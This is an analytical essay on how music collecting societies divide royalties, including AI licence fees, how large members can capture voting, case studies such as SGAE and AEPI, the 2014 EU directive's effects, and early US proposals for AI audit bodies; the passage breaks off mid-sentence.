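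The Trichordist had predicted that the Office might continue the designation only on conditions, such as an outside review of whether the MLC's payments are correct. The Office continued it and made recommendations instead. Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation* reports that they covered better database tools, more disclosure of match rates and more openness about investments, much the same subjects the critics had raised. The next review should begin in January 2029. If the MLC keeps to its plan, it will have been dividing money by market share for almost two years by then.

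### Who should receive licence money from AI companies?

A streaming service reports which recording it played. A company that trains a music generator on a million songs can list those songs, but it has no record of which ones contributed to a particular output. This is because training adjusts a very large set of numbers in the model a little at a time, every song affects many of the same numbers, and the model uses them all together to produce a new track. So when a collecting society receives the licence fee, it can't match any of it to particular songs.

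Collecting societies have so far made more progress on getting paid by AI companies than on dividing the money. In 2024 GEMA, the German society for songwriters, composers and publishers, proposed a licence under which an AI company would pay 30% of its net income, plus a share of what the generated music later earned. In January 2025 GEMA sued Suno, a music generator, over tracks that GEMA said closely resembled well-known songs.

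GEMA also sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and so contained copies of them. The court found that both those copies and the chatbot's answers infringed copyright, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not cover them. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling.

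The judgment helps a society negotiate a licence but does little to help it share out the fee. When a chatbot prints the words of a song, anyone can see whose song it is. Most generated music does not copy anything so recognisable, and a flat fee of 30% of income determines how much money there is to divide, but not who should receive it.

STIM, the Swedish collecting society, has tried to address directly how AI licence money is divided among songwriters. In September 2025 it launched a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' songs in return for fees and a share of revenue. The first licensee was Songfox, a start-up whose users make songs with AI. The licence relies on attribution software from a separate company, Sureel, which is meant to trace each output to the songs that influenced it, so that STIM has a basis for paying the writers of those songs.

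One natural definition of a song's influence is how much the output would change if the company had trained the model without that song. Measuring this exactly for a million songs would take a million extra training runs, so in practice software has to estimate it. The definition also understates the influence of nearly identical songs. Removing either of two such songs changes almost nothing because the other is still there, so each appears to have almost no influence, even if the model could not have produced the output without at least one of them. Averaging a song's effect over many different combinations of songs would be fairer, but that requires even more computing and approximation.

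A society can avoid these problems by using a simpler rule, but the choice of rule greatly affects how much each rights holder receives. Suppose a society has £10 million from AI licences to distribute. One publisher owns 10% of the songs in the training data and earns 40% of streaming royalties, and the attribution software estimates that its songs account for 25% of the influence on outputs. The publisher receives £1 million if the society pays every song equally, £4 million if it follows streaming royalties and £2.5 million if it uses the software.

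Equal payment makes sense because the company copied every song, streaming royalties are a rough guide to which songs people value, and attribution comes closest to paying for actual use. But a songwriter who suspects an error in a streaming payment can look for missing plays, whereas there is nothing to check an influence score against. If the society chooses streaming royalties because they are cheap and familiar, it will divide the whole pool by market share. The publisher will then lose £1.5 million if the other members persuade the society to switch to the software.

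## How do large members come to control a society meant for all?

A society's members vote on the rule for dividing its money, or elect the directors who choose it. A publisher that stands to gain £1.5 million from one formula will put far more effort into that vote than a songwriter who stands to lose £9. The society's constitution often gives large members a further advantage.

### How 2% of the members can hold 67% of the votes

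Suppose a society has 10,000 members with one vote each, and it grants an extra vote for every £1,000 a member earns in royalties. Two hundred members earn £100,000 each, and the rest earn less than £1,000. Each of the 200 now has 101 votes, or 20,200 between them, while the other 9,800 members still have one each. The 200 are 2% of the members but hold 67% of the 30,000 votes, just enough to change the society's constitution if doing so requires a two-thirds majority.

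The society could cap votes at ten per member, which would cut the large members' share to 17% if everyone voted. But a member who earns £50 a year has little reason to spend an evening on distribution rules. If all 200 large members vote and only one in ten of the others does, the large members are back at 67% despite the cap.

| Voting rule | The 200's share if everyone votes | Their share if one in ten small members votes |
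|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 2% | 17% |
| Extra votes, capped at ten in total | 17% | 67% |
| Extra votes, no cap | 67% | 95% |

Proxies, which let one person vote on behalf of an absent member, could help small members who can't travel to a meeting. But they are easiest to collect for someone who already deals with many members, such as a publisher with hundreds of songwriters under contract. If the 200 held proxies from 1,000 absent members, they would cast 55% of the votes even with one vote per member.

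A minimum attendance rule offers little protection if the minimum is low. At AKM, the Austrian society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, the general meeting needs only a tenth of the ordinary members, present or represented, and most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast (AKM, *Transparenzbericht 2025*, 2026). In a society with 1,000 ordinary members, 51 votes could therefore be enough to pass most decisions.

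### Membership classes and reserved seats

A society can also favour high earners by deciding who counts as a full member. GEMA, the German society, has 103,094 members, according to its *Annual Report 2025 infosheet*. Only a few thousand are "ordinary" members, who vote at the general meeting in their own right. The others elect several dozen delegates, so each delegate represents more than a thousand people.

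For many years, GEMA required a songwriter to earn €30,000 in royalties over five consecutive years to become an ordinary member, and a publisher to earn €75,000. Each ordinary member has one vote, so a star has no more votes than a songwriter who averages €6,000 a year. This gives top earners less power than weighting votes by earnings without a cap, but most members still have no direct vote.

AKM has similar classes, and its non-ordinary members act through delegates on only some matters. It divides its ordinary members into lyricists, composers and publishers, and a change to its statutes needs two-thirds of the votes in each group. This rule stops composers from outvoting lyricists, but it also lets just over a third of the publishers' votes block a reform that every writer supports.

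The division between classes is sharper still at PPL, the British society for recorded music. PPL's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) explains that record companies can be members, while performers are not members, although PPL has duties to them as rightholders.

PRS instead reserves board seats for songwriters and publishers. About 165,000 of its roughly 175,000 members are songwriters, and almost all the rest are publishers, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *David Alexander de Horne Rowntree v Performing Right Society Limited* (2025). PRS for Music's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 lists ten writer directors, ten publisher directors, four independent directors and the chief executive. Songwriters therefore have about one seat for every 16,500 members, while publishers have about one for every 1,000.

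PRS regards having equal numbers of writer and publisher directors as fair, and since publishers can take up to half of a song's royalties, the split of seats roughly matches the split of royalties. The individual directors' stakes are much less equal. In 2025 PRS paid £145.4 million in royalties to its publisher directors and parties related to them, such as their companies, and £2.6 million to its writer directors and their related parties. It calculated these payments in the same way as everyone else's, so they are not evidence of favouritism, but a small change in the distribution rules could matter far more to some directors than to others.

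PRS also acknowledges that many of its directors have links to its customers, and that some work for the same corporate group as a customer. Such a director could have an interest on both sides of a licence negotiation, although PRS says these transactions are at arm's length.

### The case for weighted votes

Small members may still be better off if large members have more votes. If a society's costs rise by one percentage point of royalties, a member who earns £100,000 loses £1,000, enough to justify a day reading the accounts, while a member who earns £50 loses 50p. When the large member gets the increase reversed, every small member benefits without any effort, which eases the monitoring problem that follows from Olson's argument.

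Votes weighted by earnings are also not obviously out of proportion to what members have at stake. If the 9,800 small members earn an average of £500, the 200 large members earn about 80% of the royalties but hold 67% of the votes. The EU's 2014 directive allows societies to restrict voting rights based on earnings if the restrictions are fair and proportionate.

Small members have another reason to compromise when large members threaten to leave. Suppose a society collects £20 million a year and has fixed costs of £2 million, or 10%. If large members leave and take £8 million of that income with them, the same costs come out of £12 million and take 16.7% of it. A small member whose songs earned £100 before costs would then receive £83 instead of £90. The society would also lose some of the bargaining power that a full catalogue gives all its members.

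On the same figures, small members would have to pay an extra £800,000 a year in costs if the large members left. To keep the large catalogues, they should therefore be willing to offer better terms worth up to that amount, plus the value of the bargaining power they would otherwise lose. If the large members demand more than that, the small members would do better to let them leave. But large members who control the vote have no reason to stop at that limit, and small members can rarely calculate it.

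The monitoring argument is also stronger for decisions about costs and licence fees than for decisions about distribution. Large and small members both want low costs and high fees, so extra votes for members who monitor the society closely can help everyone. But when members divide a fixed pool of money, the large ones may use their closer attention to gain at the small ones' expense. A society could reasonably weight votes on its budget while requiring separate majorities of large and small members for its distribution rules.

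### Telling capture from fraud and poor management

A songwriter who is paid too little cannot tell from the payment why. Large members may have voted through a lawful rule that favours them, someone may have broken the rules to claim money, or the managers may have been slow, careless or expensive.

These problems need different remedies. New voting rules will not stop someone from submitting false claims, and the police cannot act against a lawful formula that favours publishers. If managers hold on to money they should pay out, members need prompt accounts, payment deadlines and the power to replace those managers. Real cases often combine these problems, and fixing only one can leave the others in place.

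### VG Wort and the publishers' share

VG Wort collects money for German writers and their publishers. Some of this money comes from levies on copiers and similar devices, which compensate rightholders for private copying. For years VG Wort paid publishers a fixed share of up to half, whether or not the writers had transferred their claims to them.

A dispute in Belgium made that practice vulnerable. Hewlett-Packard was contesting the levies that a society called Reprobel claimed on its printers, and Belgian law gave publishers half of the money. In *Hewlett-Packard Belgium v Reprobel*, in November 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a member state could not do this unless publishers had a duty to let authors benefit, even indirectly, from the money taken from them. The compensation was for harm to the holders of the right to copy, and the relevant directive did not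 count publishers among them.

In April 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to VG Wort, in a case brought by Martin Vogel, an academic author. It ruled that VG Wort could pay publishers only for claims that authors had assigned to them. VG Wort then asked publishers to return payments going back to 2012.

Publishers regained much of their lost share through legislation. At the end of 2016 the German parliament allowed authors to agree, after publication, to share the money with their publishers. A 2019 EU directive let member states give publishers a share by law, and Germany did so in 2021. Authors now receive at least two-thirds unless the society sets a different division. On €90 of levy money, an author who had received €45 under an equal split became entitled to the full €90 after the 2016 ruling, and to at least €60 under the 2021 default.

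Of these cases, this one comes closest to capture by a class of members, because the rule was open, VG Wort applied it as written, and publishers gained from it at the authors' expense. It still falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because publishers invest in the works that people copy, and VG Wort could have believed in good faith that they deserved a share. Vogel succeeded because the court could check the society's rule against a law that set out who was entitled to the money. Olson would not have expected him to sue, since most of the benefit went to other authors.

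### SGAE and "the Wheel"

Spain's SGAE represents songwriters, composers, publishers and authors of audiovisual and stage works. Some of its members earned large sums from music that television channels played through the night, when few people were watching. In the scheme, known as *La Rueda* (the Wheel), broadcasters used music whose copyright they owned as background to these night-time programmes, then collected the royalties, according to a news report on Torial, a site where journalists post their work. According to the trade newsletter Legrand Network (2019), some SGAE executives and a handful of local publishers claimed the money.

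The scheme worked because SGAE did not reduce payments enough when the audience was small. Suppose a society divides €10 million by minutes of music, and 40% of the minutes are at night. Night-time music then earns €4 million, even if it reaches only 2% of the audience. If the society also gives members extra votes for earnings, those who profit from the payment rule can use their added votes to keep it.

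In 2017 Spanish police raided SGAE's headquarters and arrested 18 people. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, recommended changes to SGAE's governance and distribution in an April 2018 report. That July, five large publishers asked to remove their catalogues from the society, complaining about its treatment of international repertoire, as Music Business Worldwide reported. CISAC found that SGAE had made too little progress, and its members voted in May 2019 to expel it temporarily. CISAC (2019) cited discriminatory treatment of rightholders and unfair distribution of royalties.

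In April 2020, Legrand Network (2020) reported that, after SGAE's expulsion, CISAC still found some of its measures insufficient and wanted a separate pool for night-time music, capped at 15%. SGAE had rejoined the confederation by March 2021, after changing how it elected its boards, adopting a code of conduct and capping night-time royalties at 20%, according to Music Ally's *Spanish collecting society SGAE rejoins Cisac after reforms* (2021). In the example above, a 20% cap would cut the night-time money from €4 million to €2 million.

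The arrests concerned suspected fraud, but CISAC's complaints also covered lawful rules and conflicts of interest. A cap deals with both, because it limits what anyone can gain from night-time music without requiring proof of who cheated. The case also shows that the largest members don't always win, since some of the world's biggest music publishers lost out while smaller companies with influence inside SGAE did well. The big publishers' threat to leave probably helped other members whose music played in the daytime.

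### AEPI and the cost of closing a society

AEPI was the oldest and most powerful collecting society in Greece. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The adventures and misadventures of the implementation of the Directive* (2018) explains that Greek law did not require any particular legal form, so AEPI could operate as a for-profit company.

An Ernst & Young audit ordered by the Ministry of Culture found that AEPI was holding back €42.5 million from rightholders at the end of 2014. In *Mismanagement and lack of transparency at the Hellenic Society*, a question to the European Commission, the Greek member of the European Parliament Grammatikakis (2017) also complained of "huge salaries" for board members. The Greek newspaper Proto Thema reported in *Big scandal with the Hellenic Society for the Protection of Intellectual Property* (2017) that the chief executive earned €635,565 a year.

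The creators lost income again when many businesses stopped paying for their music licences after the audit became public, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog. In March 2017 Greece changed the law so that the ministry could appoint a temporary commissioner to run a failing society, and in May 2018 AEPI lost its licence.

Autodia, a rival society, tried to take over AEPI's work, but the government set up a new division of the Hellenic Copyright Organisation to do it. That organisation also supervises collecting societies, so the state now supervised the societies it competed with. IQ Magazine (2019) reported that an alliance of European songwriters and composers complained to the European Commission that Greek creators could not access their performance income. The Hellenic Competition Commission (2022) set AEPI's fine in an older competition case at zero because of the legal ceiling on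 fines.

AEPI's conduct benefited its well-paid managers and board members, not its most successful songwriters. Equal voting rights for songwriters would have done little in a company that answered to its shareholders. Earlier audits and enforceable payment deadlines might have helped more. The Greek government eventually punished the company, but withdrawing the dominant society's licence also stops payments to its members unless a replacement is ready.

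### The songwriters' case against PRS

In June 2024 nine songwriters and PACE Rights Management, a company that licenses live performances, sued PRS in the High Court in London. The songwriters included Robert Fripp of King Crimson and Jim and William Reid of The Jesus and Mary Chain. The claimants argued that smaller acts subsidise larger ones and that PRS obstructs members who want to withdraw their live rights and license concerts themselves (McLaughlin, 2024, *Bands and musicians sue British copyright company over live performing rights*).

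Much of the dispute concerns the Major Live Concert Service, which PRS offers to acts at venues with a capacity above 5,000. MusicRadar's *The smaller PRS members are subsidising the larger members* reports that PRS charges £125 per concert under this service. For other concerts it deducts 23% of the royalties, up to a maximum of £1,250. If royalties are 4.2% of ticket sales in every case, the fees for three imaginary concerts are:

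| Concert | Ticket sales | Royalties | PRS's fee | Fee as a share of royalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club | £5,000 | £210 | £48 | 23% |
| Theatre | £150,000 | £6,300 | £1,250 | 20% |
| Stadium | £1.5 million | £63,000 | £125 | 0.2% |

The theatre act has a stronger complaint than the club act, since it pays ten times as much as the stadium act for a concert a tenth of the size. The claimants emphasise the gap between 23% and 0.2%, but that comparison is weaker because processing a set list costs about the same however many tickets the band sells, and the club act pays less than the stadium act in pounds.

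In its defence, PRS argued that concerts at larger venues tend to have professional managers and rightholders who administer them efficiently, according to Complete Music Update's *PRS says claim it dubbed venues and managers "inefficient" and "unprofessional"* (2024). PRS also accused PACE of delaying royalties by failing to follow its procedures, and denied working against small songwriters, pointing to its hardship grants and workshops.

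Small acts subsidise large ones only if a stadium concert costs PRS more to administer than the £125 fee. If it costs £500, for example, other members pay the remaining £375. Even then, the discount could be worthwhile if it kept a large act that would otherwise leave and stop contributing to shared costs. When PRS for Music relaunched the service, it said it had cut the fees further after a survey of "key artist representatives", so large acts evidently have a way to influence their own terms.

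The case appears to be unresolved. In its 2025 accounts, PRS set money aside to enforce and defend its tariffs and operations in the live and cinema sectors, but did not name the claim. The songwriters complain that PRS is spending members' money to defend policies that harm them, and if PRS loses, its members will also bear much of the cost of losing.

The same difficulty arose in a separate claim by David Rowntree, the drummer of Blur. He sought to sue on behalf of PRS's songwriters over its division of unmatched royalties, which he said favoured publishers. The Competition Appeal Tribunal struck out the claim in August 2025, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in June 2026 (*Rowntree v PRS*, 2026). According to Solicitors Journal's *Rowntree v Performing Right Society* (2026), the claim had not identified an alternative distribution rule that would show the existing one to be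 unfair. Responding to the tribunal's ruling, PRS for Music (2025) said the songwriters were in effect suing themselves. PRS has no shareholders, so any damages would ultimately have come out of its members' royalties.

Damages are therefore a poor remedy for an unfair rule in a member-owned society, and songwriters would gain more from a court order to change the rule. But to win one, they would need to show what the rule should have been. Vogel could point to a statutory right to the money, whereas PRS's songwriters would have to propose a fairer formula and support it with data, most of which PRS holds.

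## What did the 2014 EU directive require, and did it work?

Unlike Vogel, members of other societies often had no law to rely on when a payment was late, a deduction seemed too high or the accounts were missing. In 2014 the European Parliament and Council adopted Directive 2014/26/EU, which set minimum rules on all three and gave member states until April 2016 to write them into national law. The rules gave rightholders more information and clearer rights, but there is much less evidence that they made societies pay out more of the money or pay it sooner.

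### What had gone wrong

Before proposing the directive, the European Commission (2012) looked at 27 major national societies. Eight had no financial statements online and five had only incomplete ones, so rightholders could not check how much nearly half of the societies had paid out in a year. The societies that disclosed their speed of payment distributed between 27% and 45% of the money in the year they collected it. Between 5% and 10% of collections were still unpaid three years later. In 2010 the major authors' societies owed rightholders €3.6 billion.

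Some societies also handled this money badly. SIAE, the Italian society for authors and publishers, reported a loss of €35.2 million in 2008 on debt issued by the bank Lehman Brothers. Others paid their running costs out of undistributed royalties, which made them look cheap to run and gave them less reason to find the owners. Some made deductions for social and cultural purposes only from money going abroad.

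Most societies said self-regulation would be enough. But societies in Bulgaria, Italy and Latvia had reportedly ignored a 2006 agreement between music publishers and authors' societies to give publishers a third of board seats. The European Commission chose binding rules. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) estimated that the new financial reports and audits would cost all EU societies together about €4.1 million a year, or roughly 7 cents for every €100 of the approximately €6.1 billion they had collected in 2009. The Commission had no data to estimate the cost of the new rules on handling money.

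### Joining, voting and leaving

Article 4 requires societies to act in the best interests of the rightholders they represent and forbids them to impose obligations that are not objectively necessary. This gives courts and regulators a stated purpose to judge a society by, which Carpenter and Moss consider essential for identifying capture. It does not help much when rightholders' interests conflict, as when a lyricist and a publisher both claim the same money.

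Article 5 lets a songwriter choose a society anywhere in the EU, have it manage only some rights or only some countries, and later withdraw those rights on no more than six months' notice. Spain's competition authority had complained that mandates and notice periods in Spain were too long.

Article 6 requires societies to admit members on objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and to represent different categories of members fairly in their decisions. Some societies had reportedly refused to admit foreign rightholders, and societies in Greece and Poland had kept out music publishers. Article 7 protects people whom a society represents but does not admit as members, such as performers in a society that only record companies can join. They can ask for information about their works and use the society's complaints procedure, but they have no right to vote.

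Article 8 moves important decisions from the board to a general meeting, which the society must hold at least once a year. The members decide the general policies on distribution, deductions and investment. They also appoint and dismiss the directors and approve their pay, although a society with two boards can let its supervisory board choose the managers. Member states may let a society restrict votes by length of membership as well as by earnings. The consumer organisation BEUC (2013) had objected that this would create two tiers of members.

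The directive sets no limit on the large members' share of the vote, so a small minority could still hold most of the votes. It does more to restrict proxies. A member cannot appoint one who has a conflict of interest, which may prevent a songwriter from appointing a publisher. Each proxy is valid for one meeting, and the holder must vote as instructed. A publisher could therefore no longer collect blank proxies from its own songwriters, but a successful songwriter could still collect them from others.

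Article 9 requires each society to have a supervisory body that continuously monitors its managers, because thousands of scattered members cannot. Every year, the body's members and the managers must declare to the general meeting their conflicts of interest, their pay and the royalties they received from the society. BEUC wanted independent authorities to supervise the managers instead. Its concern about internal supervision was reasonable, since members who dominate the general meeting can also dominate the body it elects.

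### How long a society can keep the money

Article 11 requires a society to keep royalties separate from its own money in its accounts. It can use them only to pay rightholders and to cover deductions its members have approved, and it must invest them in the rightholders' interests. These rules address losses like SIAE's and the practice of covering running costs with rightholders' money.

Under Article 12, management fees cannot exceed costs that the society can justify and document. This limit catches hidden profits better than waste, because a society can also document wasteful spending. A related rule stops a society from taking social or cultural deductions out of a sister society's money unless the sister society consents.

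Several countries therefore cap operating costs at 15% to 20% of revenue, which small societies can struggle to meet. A society with fixed costs of €300,000 spends 10% of its revenue on them if it collects €3 million, but 30% if it collects €1 million. In 2023 one country replaced its 15% standard with a separate standard for each society.

Article 13 sets deadlines for payment. If a society's financial year is the calendar year, they work like this for royalties it collects in January 2024:

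| Latest date | What the society must do |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Pay the owners it has found |
| 31 December 2025 | Tell its members and sister societies which works still have missing owners |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish the list if the owners are still missing |

The nine-month limit runs from the end of the financial year in which the money was collected, so a society can legally take almost 21 months to pay a song's owner. If the money goes through a foreign society, that society has another six months to pay it out. A society can also miss the deadline for objective reasons, such as a broadcaster failing to report what it played.

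At the end of 2027, the society can declare any remaining money non-distributable, provided it has taken all necessary measures to find the owners. The general meeting then decides how to use the money, although a member state can limit the choice, for example to social, cultural and educational purposes. The Commission had proposed a five-year wait. A shorter wait stops money from piling up but leaves less time to look for the owners.

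Large publishers also still have much of their incentive not to look for the owners under this rule, because those with enough votes can let the three years run out and then decide who gets the money. The duty to search gives small creators a legal argument against this, but the duty protects them only if someone checks the search.

### What a society must publish, and where to complain

Article 22 requires each collecting society to publish a transparency report within eight months of the end of each financial year. An auditor must check the accounting information, and the report must stay online for five years. Under the Annex, the report must include revenue for each type of right and use, costs, deductions, and money not yet attributed to rightholders. It must also explain any late payments and how the society spent the money it deducted for social and cultural purposes.

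A member can use these figures to see that unpaid money is growing, but not to detect matching errors.

Under Article 33, a society must have a complaints procedure for its members and give written reasons when it rejects a complaint. Article 34 lets member states offer independent dispute resolution, and requires it for disputes over online music licences that cover several countries. Article 35 gives users such as broadcasters and festivals access to a court or an expert body. Article 36 requires every member state to appoint an authority that monitors societies and can punish them. Members, users and other interested parties must be able to report breaches to this authority. For people with small stakes, this right to report matters most, because they can use it without paying for a lawsuit.

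### What the 2021 review measured

Only five member states met the deadline: Denmark, Estonia, Ireland, Slovakia and the United Kingdom. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against the other 23 and in December 2017 referred the last four to the Court of Justice, but all four passed the necessary laws before it ruled. The delay made the directive harder to assess. The Commission published its review in November 2021, but royalties collected in 2018 could not become non-distributable until the end of 2021.

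The European Commission's *Report on the application of Directive 2014/26/EU on collective management of copyright* (2021) drew on meetings with interested groups and two studies. The Commission's *Study on selected issues relating to the application of the CRM Directive* covered governance and finances and included a survey of rightholders. The *Study on emerging issues on collective licensing practices in the digital environment* examined cross-border licensing through surveys, interviews and a workshop.

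In 2012 the Commission had promised to monitor the directive with a "well-defined set of indicators". Its later evidence does not repeat the measurements it had made then:

| Problem | Evidence in 2012 | Evidence in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing accounts | 13 of 27 major societies had no full financial statements online | National authorities thought most societies published what they had to |
| Slow payment | Some societies paid out 27–45% of the money in the year of collection | Fewer than half of societies said they had paid over 90% of sums due within nine months of the year's end |
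| Money unpaid after three years | 5–10% of collections | No figure |

The payment figure is disappointing but hard to interpret. A society that paid 89% on time falls into the same group as one that paid 20%, and a tiny society counts as much as a huge one. Some late payments would also have been lawful. The societies reported their own data, so the true figure may be worse.

In the survey, 74% of rightholders agreed that their society acted in their best interests when collecting and distributing royalties, but only about half were positive about its transparency, its accountability and their own influence on its decisions. Some wanted to know how the society calculated their payments, and others complained that boards took important decisions without asking members.

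The 74% depends heavily on who answered. The true figure would be about 59% if satisfied rightholders were twice as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones, and about 85% if the reverse were true. A survey like this would also tend to miss songwriters who do not know that a society owes them money. Other songwriters may be satisfied only because they cannot tell what a better society would have paid them.

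There was no comparison group either, so even an accurate survey could not show what the directive had changed. Some countries passed their laws late, so the Commission could have partly solved this problem by comparing them with countries that acted earlier, but it reported no such comparison. If unpaid royalties had fallen in Denmark and Estonia from 2016, and elsewhere only after each country passed its law, that would have been good evidence that the directive was working, though the comparison would have needed to adjust for countries such as France and Belgium that had already tightened their rules.

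### Why so few members left

In the same survey, 3% of rightholders said they had withdrawn all their rights from a society in the previous four years, and another 6% had withdrawn some. The Commission suggested that most stayed because they were satisfied. Most of those who left found it easy, which supports that explanation, but rightholders who wanted to leave and had no alternative would also have stayed.

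Many rightholders had no practical alternative to their society. In some countries only one society manages a particular right, sometimes because the law gives it that role. Rightholders rarely choose a foreign society, and doing so would change little for music in cafés and concert halls. The Commission had foreseen this in 2012, when it wrote that outside the online market there was "no real prospect of competition" within a territory. Article 5 therefore gave songwriters a right that was more useful online than in offline markets, where societies were strongest.

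Leaving can also take a long time. Nearly half of the societies surveyed let withdrawals take effect only at the end of the financial year, which the directive allows. If a songwriter gives such a society six months' notice on 1 August 2025, the notice runs out at the end of January 2026, just after a new financial year has begun. The society can then keep the rights until 31 December 2026, 17 months after the songwriter gave notice. Withdrawals took anything from a few working days to more than a year, and some rightholders complained that societies charged them for leaving.

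Some rightholders and users preferred a single society anyway, because it keeps the catalogue together. But if members can't leave, they depend on votes, published accounts and regulators to keep the society honest.

### Reports that members cannot compare

The Commission found in 2021 that societies generally published their reports, but with different levels of detail, so members could not easily compare them even to see whether their own society was unusually slow or expensive. Many of the same problems remained four years later. The Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire on the Challenges facing Collective Management Organizations* (2025), which summarises replies from 24 member states, lists late reports, inconsistent data and explanations that hid management failings.

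Some societies count revenue when they receive it and others when they become entitled to it. Suppose a society has costs of €1.2 million, receives €9 million during the year, and is owed another €1 million for licences it sold in December. Its costs are 13.3% of revenue by the first method and 12% by the second. A member comparing two societies that use different methods could easily misjudge which is cheaper.

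Some reports also gave no figures for earlier years, so readers could not tell whether a problem was growing. Societies do not have to disclose warnings or penalties they have received, and in one country a society cannot correct a report after publishing it. A common accounting format would solve some of these problems fairly cheaply, because societies already pay to produce and audit the figures.

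### Regulators who seldom punish

National authorities have the power to deal with societies that members cannot leave or assess. Most countries had such an authority before the directive, usually a ministry or an intellectual property office, though one country reported that its societies had been unsupervised. Authorities now inspect accounts, request documents and sometimes attend general meetings.

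Some national authorities have few resources for auditing collecting societies. In one country, two employees carry out the audits, one an expert in copyright and the other in accounting. Another country's authority cannot order an audit at all. Two countries had the power to audit societies but had never used it, and one said this was because audits cost money and no rightholder had complained. The lack of complaints is a poor reason not to audit, since a songwriter who is missing a few pounds will probably not complain to a ministry.

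Failures to pay rightholders efficiently were among the most common breaches that authorities found. These included doing too little to find missing rightholders, even though a society must try to find them before it can treat their money as non-distributable. Authorities also found unjustifiably high deductions for operating costs and for social and cultural purposes.

Many countries had never imposed a sanction, and many said that a warning was usually enough. Warnings may well work, especially on a society that fears losing its authorisation, which happened to AEPI in Greece. But penalties may also be rare because nobody is looking closely. Fines ranged from €800 to €880,000. A fine of €800 would not deter much, because a society that pays out €10 million one year late and earns 3% interest on it makes €300,000.

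The directive also allows authorities to work together when a society operates across borders, but they seldom do so formally. Of 22 authorities that answered a survey for the 2021 review, two had notified a counterpart abroad in the previous five years about a possible breach of the rules on cross-border music licences. Independent dispute resolution for these licences was also little used. Of the 19 authorities that had such a procedure, three reported that anyone had used it under the new law.

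### Was the Commission right to leave the directive alone?

The Commission concluded in 2021 that the directive had a positive effect and did not need a review. The Society of Audiovisual Authors welcomed this on behalf of 33 societies in *The Collective Rights Management Directive* (2022). It wrote that "almost half" of societies had paid over 90% of the money within nine months, while the Commission had written "less than half". Both phrases describe the same result, but only the Commission's makes it clear that most societies had not reached 90%.

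When the Commission reached its conclusion, it was still examining complaints about legal monopolies, the distribution of royalties and rightholders' freedom to choose who represents them. Some complainants said that national laws reserved non-distributable money for certain rightholders on discriminatory grounds. A complaint in the music sector concerned voting rules that limited smaller members' influence. These complaints concern the problems the directive was meant to solve, though they do not prove that it had failed.

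The Commission's decision not to change the rules was defensible, since many countries had applied them for only a few years. Its claim that the directive had a positive effect is less well supported. The directive probably improved how collecting societies publish their accounts, which authorities can check on the societies' websites. But the Commission would have needed to measure the unpaid money again to know whether rightholders were better off.

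### Court rulings and proposals since the review

The most important later ruling, *Liberi editori e autori (LEA) v Jamendo* (2024), concerned for-profit managers. Italian law reserved the licensing of authors' rights for SIAE and other collective management organisations. One of them, LEA, sued Jamendo, a for-profit company from Luxembourg that had operated in Italy since 2004. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the directive gives rightholders no right to choose a for-profit manager, because the right to choose in Article 5 covers only collective management organisations.

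Jamendo's position was nonetheless much stronger after the ruling. The Court held that the freedom to provide services under the EU treaties prevents a country from banning all for-profit managers based in other member states, though it can still impose requirements on them to protect copyright. The judges did not decide whether Italy could ban for-profit managers based in Italy, since Jamendo was not one. LEA agreed with Jamendo that the Italian law was incompatible with EU law, and the Italian government argued that the dispute was fictitious.

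According to Wolters Kluwer's *LEA v Jamendo SA*, the judgment confirms that for-profit managers can work alongside collecting societies in the EU. This gives songwriters another way to leave a collecting society, but they lose some protections if they do. A for-profit manager must provide certain information and negotiate licences in good faith, but the directive does not require it to hold a general meeting, pay within nine months, limit its fees to its costs or publish an annual transparency report.

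These companies can also choose profitable catalogues, while a collecting society normally has to accept everyone who qualifies. If successful songwriters leave, the remaining members have to cover more of the society's fixed costs. So far the effect is probably small. Only 3.6% of rightholders in the 2021 survey had ever used a for-profit manager, and no country reported having more than seven such companies in 2025.

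Governments have since begun reconsidering whether the directive is adequate. In January 2025 Poland, then holding the presidency of the Council of the European Union, argued that copyright had changed significantly since the 2021 review and called for a thorough analysis. Respondents split almost evenly on whether societies should disclose more. Supporters suggested an EU accounting standard and disclosure of penalties. Some societies replied that new rules would raise their costs or weaken them in negotiations with technology companies. Others wanted to abolish the supervisory body that Article 9 requires.

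In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) asked for evidence on a different law, the 2019 copyright directive, and on a possible new initiative. The consultation covered licensing for generative AI and payments to performers and producers for recorded music. A new law on AI licensing could bring societies much more money, which they would have to distribute under the 2014 rules unless legislators changed those too.

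## Which AI audit bodies have been proposed or enacted, and whom do they answer to?

The 2014 directive tries to make collecting societies answer to the people they pay, through general meetings, published accounts and national authorities. An AI audit body has no members to hold a meeting, so in practice it answers to whoever appoints it, pays it, reads its reports and can dismiss it. American states settled these points differently in 2026. Illinois made audits compulsory for the largest developers, California created official recognition for auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, and Connecticut ordered a pilot. A bill in Congress would give government more control over auditors than any of these laws.

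### How California's SB 813 changed on its way into law

SB 813 began as a proposal to hand much of AI regulation to private bodies. The 2025 version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the state attorney general designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) for renewable three-year terms. Each MRO would have certified AI models and applications under its own plan for reducing risk, and decertified any that fell short. If a certified system injured someone or damaged their property, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

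Suppose a developer expects claims of $100 million over faults in its system, and such a certificate would defeat half of them. The certificate is worth $50 million whether the MRO that issued it was strict or lenient. If a strict MRO would first demand $30 million of safety work and a lenient one $5 million, the developer would spend $25 million less by choosing the lenient one, and would come out ahead unless the extra work prevented at least that much in other losses. The attorney general could have declined to renew a lenient MRO's designation, but perhaps not until three years later.

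By June 2026 the presumption had gone, and a public commission had replaced the attorney general as the main decision-maker. The commission would have set standards for audits and criteria for designating auditors as IVOs. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, it would have had seven members:

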